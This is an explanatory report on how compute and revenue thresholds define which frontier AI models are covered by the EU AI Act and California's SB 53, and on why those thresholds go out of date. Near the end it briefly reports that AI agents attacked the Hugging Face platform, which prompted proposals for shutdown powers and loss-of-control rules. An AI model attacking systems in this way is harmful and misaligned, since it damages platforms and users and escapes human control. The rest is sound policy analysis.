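# Setting and updating evaluation metrics and screening thresholds for frontier AI

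## What screening thresholds do and why they go out of date

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since 2023 several governments have required the companies that build them to take steps such as notifying an authority, testing the models for dangerous abilities and protecting the model files against theft. Legislators have to specify which models such a law covers, and they usually do this with a screening threshold. They choose a metric, which is a quantity that a developer can measure, and set a value above which a model or firm gets closer scrutiny, though exceeding that value does not itself establish harm.

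Regulators have relied most on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though some American states add the developer's revenue. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The best-known American threshold, 10^26 operations, would take ten thousand of those chips about a year at full speed.

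### Screening and evaluation

A screen is a first check used to select models for closer evaluation. It has to take little time and effort, and it should work before the model exists, because a developer needs to know in advance which rules will apply. In an evaluation, testers give the finished model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of demonstrated ability that triggers duties or review. This takes skilled people and time, so nobody could do it for all of the more than 3,700 models in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.

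A simple screen will cover some harmless models, which creates paperwork for their developers and takes up the regulator's staff time. It will also miss some dangerous models, which then go unexamined. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but adds false alarms. How much a false alarm matters depends on the duties attached to the threshold. If crossing it leads only to a notice and a test, a regulator can reasonably set it low. A threshold that triggers expensive security measures is much harder to defend when it covers a harmless model. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as an initial filter that prompts notification, model evaluations and risk assessments. The results would then determine what the developer must do to reduce the risk. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that the regulator can lift them later.

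The legal instrument that contains a threshold determines who can correct it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and only the legislature can amend it unless the statute gives someone else that power. In the United States, a regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a statute, normally after proposing a text and taking public comments (notice-and-comment rulemaking). In the EU, a "regulation" is itself a law of the Parliament and the Council, such as the AI Act. A delegated act lets the European Commission change non-essential parts of an EU law, subject to objection by the Parliament or the Council. A US executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it.

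### Why regulators chose training compute

The case for compute starts from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. More compute lowers the error, and lower error tends to go with greater capability, which allows more serious misuse and wider reliance on the model. Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. Developers can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Companies that rent out computing power can verify it without learning how the model works. Evasion is difficult because training with less compute produces a less capable model if the methods stay the same. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms.

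Heim and Koessler concede that direct risk estimates or capability tests would indicate danger better, but these are harder to obtain and mostly come too late to serve as a first filter.

Compute predicts a model's capabilities less reliably than it predicts its error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. A regulator who knew only the compute could have predicted the fall in error but might still have missed the jump in arithmetic performance.

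Developers can easily measure the compute they use, but outsiders often have to guess. When Epoch AI listed the models trained with at least 10^25 operations, it had to estimate many models' compute from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not determine whether another 22 models belonged on the list. A regulator without inspection powers would depend on what developers report.

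The 10^26 threshold comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), signed by President Joe Biden on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* identifies it as the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order set 10^26 as an interim figure until the Department of Commerce defined its own technical conditions. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). By then the EU had adopted a lower threshold, 10^25, in its AI Act.

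### The arithmetic of decay

Better algorithms and better data keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a model needed 10^26 operations when a legislature set the threshold, and efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can match that model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations (10^26 / 3^2). At sixfold a year, the developer needs about 2.8 × 10^24 (10^26 / 6^2). The compute required falls tenfold in about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one.

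Threefold is a middling value among older estimates, which Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts at between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on one capability scale and related capability C to training compute F by the equation

C = k log F + b

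Here k measures how much capability a proportional increase in compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from families of models that share a single training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

The value of k is the weak point because it rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and varies greatly between families. Llama 2 alone gives about 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no decay, to 50.

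Later estimates are higher but not much more certain. Anson Ho, that study's lead author, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 that his best guess was a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability, then averages the resulting trends with subjective weights.

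| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | Matches 10^26 after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Middle of older estimates | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60× | MIRI | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The table assumes that an efficiency gain is equally large for big and small training runs, which is probably wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations helped little, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, the design used in current language models, and this gain grew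 with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this pattern holds, a threshold of 10^26 operations may go out of date quickly near the frontier, while a laboratory with 10^22 operations sees little of the benefit. The sixfold rate should therefore not be applied to ever smaller training runs.

That reassurance is also uncertain. Anson Ho points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend up to 10^23. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs but suggests this is because developers were scaling up and so looked for algorithms that work well at scale. If their compute were limited for a long time, they might find algorithms that make better use of small runs. A developer who wanted to stay below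 a legal threshold would have the same incentive to look for such algorithms.

### Too narrow and too broad

The largest training runs are growing while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI uses a growth trend of 4.6 times a year for the largest runs. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest run at the time. Two years later, the largest run is about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly twenty times the threshold, and developers well behind the leaders now cross it. With efficiency improving threefold a year, any model trained with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can also match the models that legislators originally had in mind, but the law does not cover it.

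Missing those smaller models is an error on almost any view. Whether covering the laggards is also an error depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger lies in an absolute ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone build a weapon, every competently trained model above 10^26 is at least as worrying as the ones the law was written for, and the threshold's only problem is that it now covers too few models. If society adapts, so that software gets patched and institutions learn to cope with last year's models, covering the laggards wastes the regulator's time. Heim and Koessler list considerations on each side. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the number, while evidence that the covered models pose little risk and the growing burden on less wealthy developers are reasons to raise it. They conclude that the right direction is not obvious, which means that a formula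 tied to efficiency alone would settle the question too early.

The regulator's workload is easier to forecast. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It estimated that two of them exceeded 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. To project future counts, Epoch AI estimated each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training length, then assumed that the other models would be distributed below it as they have been historically. In the median scenario, about 10 models exceed 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030, with 61 and 528 by 2030 in the low and high scenarios. Raising the threshold tenfold would delay this growth only briefly, because models above 10^27 are projected to appear only a year later and to number more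 than 100 by 2030.

These counts include only notable, publicly known models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more. But growth in compute may already have slowed. In late 2024, the press reported that companies were disappointed with the returns from ever larger runs, though Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale is not over. Anson Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Slower growth would put fewer models above the threshold, but the threshold would still miss any capable models below it.

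A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the workload nearly steady. Epoch AI projects that only 11 notable models will exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030 in its median scenario, and 56 in its high scenario. But a model can drop out of scope when a competitor trains a bigger one, even though its own abilities have not changed. A developer would also need to know the size of its competitors' runs, and Epoch AI notes that frontier developers have been publishing fewer training details.

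### Distillation and computing at the time of use

Efficiency gains make a threshold less effective over years, but distillation can bring a capable model under it in a single step. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That is about a 33-fold reduction, close to what two years of sixfold annual progress would bring. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because a student's own training compute is a poor guide to its ability.

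The teacher model has probably already crossed the threshold and been evaluated, which may reassure a regulator somewhat, but the student may belong to another company, in another country, with no duties at all. The preamble to the EU AI Act partly addresses this by counting compute used to generate synthetic data. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only the main training run, known as pre-training, because later refinement usually took about 1% as much compute and downstream developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring.

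That argument is weaker now that leading developers put much more effort into post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of roughly one year's progress at the frontier. A compute threshold set between the two would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat this pattern, so the reversal may be temporary.

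Inference compute, the computation used when a model runs, also weakens the proxy. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and users can often get better results by allowing them more computation, none of which counts towards training compute. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model. Epoch AI left such models out when it estimated training compute from test scores, because the usual relationship between the two might not hold for them.

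### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for. Existing rules mostly use compute to decide which developers must report on and test their models. A rough proxy is good enough for that, since the evaluation that follows can clear a harmless model.

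The reply works for false alarms but is much weaker for misses, because an evaluation cannot correct the screen's mistake about a model that never reaches the evaluators. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, and they recommended that regulators update the threshold and add other metrics in response. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats compute as a filter and calls for a mechanism to update the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of nine between reviews held every two years, or by a factor of a hundred if the improvement is tenfold. Heim and Koessler consider adding capability tests to catch the most able models and user counts to catch the most widely used, but neither test results nor user counts are available before training begins.

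## The EU AI Act: a number in the law that the Commission may change

The EU wrote its compute threshold into the AI Act and gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every provider (a company that places such a model on the EU market under its own name) has copyright duties. It must also document the model, unless the model qualifies for an open-source exemption. If a model has "systemic risk" under Article 51, that exemption does not apply, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's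 *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The legal test and the number

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This threshold is relative because it depends on what the best models can do at the time. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Compute is therefore evidence that a model meets the legal test, and the provider can dispute it.

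Read literally, the definition would cover only the best model and its equals. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission interprets it more broadly, as covering models "amongst" the most advanced. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission also states in them that the level of high-impact capabilities is not fixed and that it expects the level to change.

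A fixed compute threshold cannot identify the most advanced models for long, because those models keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 46 times as much compute as the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations is still presumed to match the most advanced models, although it probably does not.

The definition also affects whether a regulator should raise or lower a threshold as AI improves, a question Heim and Koessler left open. If a law is aimed at the most advanced models of the day, regulators have a reason to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The EU's wording favours raising it, at least while more compute still goes with more capability. Relying on that link is risky, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

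### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notice can therefore arrive before there is a model to test. The provider must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the calculation.

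According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can contest the classification by arguing, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks despite meeting the threshold. Meeting the 10^25 threshold therefore creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that stands unless the provider shows otherwise.

Under the guidelines, a provider can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities by submitting benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also wants details that affect capability, such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, which should help a provider whose model is just above it. A provider can instead concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it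 poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for that argument, because a model that needs safeguards still has risks to manage.

The provider must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission sends a draft decision and hears the provider's reply. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the heavier duties continue to apply until it decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

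The EU imposes all of a provider's duties at once and lifts them later if the provider successfully contests its classification, whereas Heim and Koessler would let test results decide most of those duties. A false alarm is therefore more burdensome under the EU's approach.

### Designation

The Commission can also classify a model by its own decision, which the Act calls designation. It can do this when a provider has failed to make a required notification, or when a model has not crossed the threshold but has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

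Annex XIII lists the criteria for that judgement. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, which can also be indicated by cost, time or energy use. The remaining criteria, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of registered end-users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission adds in its answers to common questions that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves).

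The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but does not have to designate the model.

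| Situation | Who has to act | When the heavier duties start or end |
|---|---|---|
| Model exceeds 10^25 | Provider notifies the Commission | Start when the model meets the condition |
| Provider contests the classification and wins | Provider supplies the evidence | End when the Commission informs the provider |
| Provider failed to notify | Commission designates the model | Start from the moment the model met the condition |
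| Model has equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | Commission designates the model | Start when the Commission informs the provider |

The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 has no matching provision for a model that exceeded the compute threshold. The provider of such a model presents its arguments against classification when it notifies the Commission. A model that was at the frontier at notification may therefore keep its classification after other models have overtaken it.

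The guidelines leave a gap for strong models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model falls under Article 51(1)(a) as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider then has the heavier duties. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators, only compute thresholds trigger notification under the guidelines. A provider could therefore have these duties without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. It could also honestly believe that the model does not qualify, because the Commission has not yet specified, by delegated act, how to measure high-impact capabilities.

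### How the Commission counts compute

The guidelines' annex offers two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. A common architecture-based approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations by this estimate.

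The Act counts cumulative compute, which under Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, includes the main training run, producing synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. The total excludes inference compute. If a company spends 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^24 on later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the main run, but the EU's method better accounts for the recent growth of post-training. Providers below the threshold have to keep counting, even after release.

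The Commission treats everything that a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. This prevents a provider from dividing its training among several named versions to keep each below 10^25. It also means that the provider does not have to submit a separate notification for each update.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports a similar rule for distilled models. The compute count for a distilled or compressed version of a model trained with more than 10^23 operations must take the original's compute into account. Under this rule, a company cannot escape the threshold by training a smaller model on its own larger one. The rule is harder to apply when the larger model belongs to a competitor that does not publish the compute used to train it.

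A separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Under the draft guidelines, as Pinsent Masons described them, a company became the provider of a systemic-risk model if its modification used more than a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, assumed that no existing modification was that large. The final guidelines also set a compute threshold for modifying models with high-impact capabilities, and crossing it triggers notification.

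The guidelines contain another number that the Commission chose itself. To decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, they use 10^23 operations together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The draft had used 10^22, but the Commission dropped that figure because the models that supported it were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it did not consider representative. It opened the consultation on 22 April 2025 and published the new figure on 18 July.

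The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. A legal update on Mondaq dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. Because the day and month match, the update probably gives the wrong year for the 2025 text rather than referring to a revised version.

### The power to change the number

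Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. These acts can change the number and add benchmarks or other indicators. The article cites algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Under Recital 111, 10^25 is an initial threshold that should change over time, and the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society.

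The article contains no timetable, so the duty depends on the Commission's view of when a change is necessary. In its answers to common questions, the Commission mentions a yearly review of the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment and law enforcement. For the compute threshold, it says only that it can adapt it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces the procedure in Article 97. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either institution can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They cannot rewrite it. The act can take effect sooner if both say early that they will not object.

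The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The period renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke the power at any time. Revocation would not cancel delegated acts already in force.

The objection period is short relative to the speed of change in AI. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. Over the 28 months from August 2024 to December 2026, it falls by a factor of about 13, so a capability that took 10^25 operations at the start would take about 7.7 × 10^23 at the end. On Epoch AI's growth trend, the largest runs would have grown about 35-fold over the same months, although growth may have slowed.

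### The dispute over 10^25

Criticism of the compute threshold began before the rules applied. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned that efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards successful outputs) were undermining such thresholds. It also described the Commission as under-resourced.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that by the summer France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported both a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law then under discussion.

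The threshold was still on the Commission's agenda early the next year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Procedures for investigating and fining providers came first on the list, and a draft of them did appear. Work on the criteria for systemic risk, which can be used to judge models that the threshold misses, moved down the list, though it was unclear whether this meant a delay beyond 2026.

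In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation and to ban systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026 and marks the passages the Omnibus amended, still gives 10^25 without a mark.

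By December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had adopted, or published in draft, a delegated act to change the number. It is harder to tell whether the Commission has accepted any provider's rebuttal or designated any model. The guidelines and the Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 mention no such case, but they explain the rules and would not necessarily report individual decisions. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

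The Commission has been using its other powers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures. The questions, sent in late August, did not imply that the companies had broken the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the Act can keep up with developments because its rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. This is a fair point about duties that apply to models already in scope, but it does not address the complaint that the 10^25 threshold selects the wrong models.

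### Why the power has not produced an update

The lack of a deadline is a likelier reason than the procedure for the threshold going more than two years without a change, since an uncontested act would need only about three months after adoption to take effect. Because the Commission has to act only "when necessary", it can wait without having to defend leaving the threshold alone, as it would if it had to report on it every year.

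There is also disagreement about whether to raise or lower the number. France and Germany wanted fewer companies covered. People worried about efficient models below the threshold want more companies covered, or a second indicator that catches those models. Raising the number would exempt some less advanced models, but could also exempt a well-trained model that deserves attention. Lowering it would add many companies whose models nobody considers advanced. The Commission can avoid both complaints by leaving the number as it is, which also keeps the rule predictable for companies.

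The change from 10^22 to 10^23 shows that the Commission can revise a threshold quickly when it chooses to. But this change was easy because the figure was in non-binding guidelines, the Commission was still consulting on it, and raising it reduced the number of companies affected. We therefore can't infer from it whether the harder change stalled because of legal procedure, politics or a shortage of staff.

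The Commission could also reasonably defend waiting. It could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so an outdated number did limited harm before then. On Epoch AI's projections, even raising the number tenfold might help only briefly. The Commission might sensibly prefer to develop a capability measure first. That argument would be stronger if the Commission had not postponed its work on the systemic-risk criteria.

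### Whether rebuttal makes up for a stale number

Rebuttal can correct some of the error for models above the threshold. The legal test moves with the frontier, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 operations has a better argument each year, even if the threshold never changes. The guidelines also allow consideration of how far a model exceeds the threshold, which may also help such a provider.

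Case-by-case rebuttal works less well as the number of covered models grows beyond the 33 that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025. For each rebuttal, the provider must submit a file and the Commission must issue a reasoned decision, whereas one delegated act could release all the clear cases together. The Act also describes a successful rebuttal as exceptional. If most newly covered models are well behind the frontier, such exceptions will become routine, and officials will have to either decide many similar cases or apply the presumption to models it does not fit.

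Smaller companies would bear much of the burden, because they have to prepare the evidence and carry out the heavier duties while they wait for a decision. Some may not want to contest the classification, since they would have to argue that their own model is not among the best.

Rebuttal cannot help with models that the 10^25 threshold misses, because their providers have no presumption to contest. These providers also usually have no reason to contact the Commission. The Commission can still designate such a model, but it or the scientific panel must first notice the model, probably after release. Only raising the threshold would leave more models to this slower route. Adding capability benchmarks under Article 51(3) would catch more of them, because meeting the benchmarks could then trigger notification as well.

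### Counting users

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has published proposals for other indicators. In October 2025 the European Commission announced six external studies from the JRC's pool of experts, on subjects including compute thresholds, modified models and safety benchmarks. One proposes a composite capability score, and another considers how many people use a model.

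Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are concerned with harms that grow with use. A slight bias in a model's answers may matter far more among a hundred million users than among a thousand, even if the model is far from the frontier. They propose that providers above certain reporting thresholds submit figures on use through their own applications and through APIs, which let other companies' software call a model. The Commission would then calibrate a reach trigger to help decide whether a model has systemic risk.

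A reach threshold would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because better algorithms do not change what it means for a million people to use a model. It could also catch a distilled model that took little compute to train but became popular. The EU already relies on user numbers to identify very large online platforms under its Digital Services Act.

Counting the people who use a model is difficult. When another company builds an application on the model, the provider may see one business customer and know little about that customer's users. If the provider publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy without reporting back. Annex XIII's presumption avoids part of this problem by counting registered business users, but 10,000 small firms may serve fewer people than one popular application.

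The Act also limits the use of reach as the sole criterion, because it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A popular model with ordinary capabilities fits that definition poorly, so the Commission would have to rely on the part of Article 51 that allows designation for an equivalent "impact". Such a threshold could not trigger testing before release, because the model would not yet have users. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues propose a reach threshold as a complement to measures of compute and capability, which would still be needed to identify dangerous models with few users.

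## California, New York and Illinois: a fixed number with a duty to review it

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, also sets a compute threshold, but no agency can change it. A state department must review it every year and send its advice to the legislature, which decides whether to amend the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have let an agency set later thresholds.

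### Who SB 53 covers

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces three definitions from the law. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

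According to the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), a committee's review of the bill, a developer who meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report. One who also exceeds the revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't prescribe standards for these documents, so a false alarm burdens a developer less than it does under the EU's heavier duties.

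California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU also counts post-training compute, but it includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which California's definition does not mention. A company that lightly modifies someone else's 10^26 model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute that company itself used or intends to use.

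The revenue test spares start-ups the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded company with few customers can train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and face only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The definition does not adjust the $500 million for inflation. At 3% a year, it would be worth about $430 million in today's money after five years, a small change compared with how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date.

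### The yearly review

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the text of the review clause. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update the three definitions. The clause gives each definition a goal. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The Department has to take five factors into account:

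- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, aligning with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, with a preference for earlier answers
- how complicated it is to decide who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests
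- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer

Compute and revenue fit the preferences for early and simple answers better than a capability test does. It is less clear whether a capability test or training compute is easier to verify, because outsiders need access to the model to repeat an evaluation and access to computing records to check compute. None of the five factors covers how well a metric predicts catastrophic harm, but the Department must also consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes and could raise the issue as part of that.

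The goal for "frontier model" is relative, like the EU's test of high-impact capabilities, so it favours raising the threshold as the leading models grow. However, SB 53 addresses catastrophic harm, which depends on a model's absolute abilities. The legislature recognised this problem. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the law's finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. But the review clause does not direct the Department to look for such models. The Department could recommend a lower threshold to catch them, though it would have to explain how that fits the goal of covering models at the frontier.

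California's tracker of official reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no completed assessment in August 2026, and there was no public sign of one by December. The first assessment is not due until 1 January 2027. The Department had agreed to review only public input that arrived before 1 June 2026.

Legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. If they acted equally fast on a recommendation delivered on 1 January 2027, the new definition would apply from January 2028, when the public input behind it would be at least 19 months old. With efficiency improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 5.7 in 19 months. The threshold of 10^26 operations was already old when California adopted it, because it dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023.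 At the same rate of progress, a developer could match an October 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 3 × 10^24 by the time the first review is due.

The office of the Governor of California (2025) listed the annual recommendations under the heading "Responsiveness" when it announced the signing. The Department must respond to new evidence, and its fixed deadline is an advantage over the EU's system, which has none. But the legislature does not have to vote on the recommendations or reply to them.

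The first changes to SB 53 may instead come from a group of experts whom Newsom ordered in September 2026 to propose stronger safety laws within two months, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing models. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) reported that the group's task included updating the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control. The resulting proposals include emergency shutdown powers and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If "all" is meant literally, those standards would also cover developers below the 10^26 threshold. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,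 Anthropic releases*.

### The agency power that California dropped

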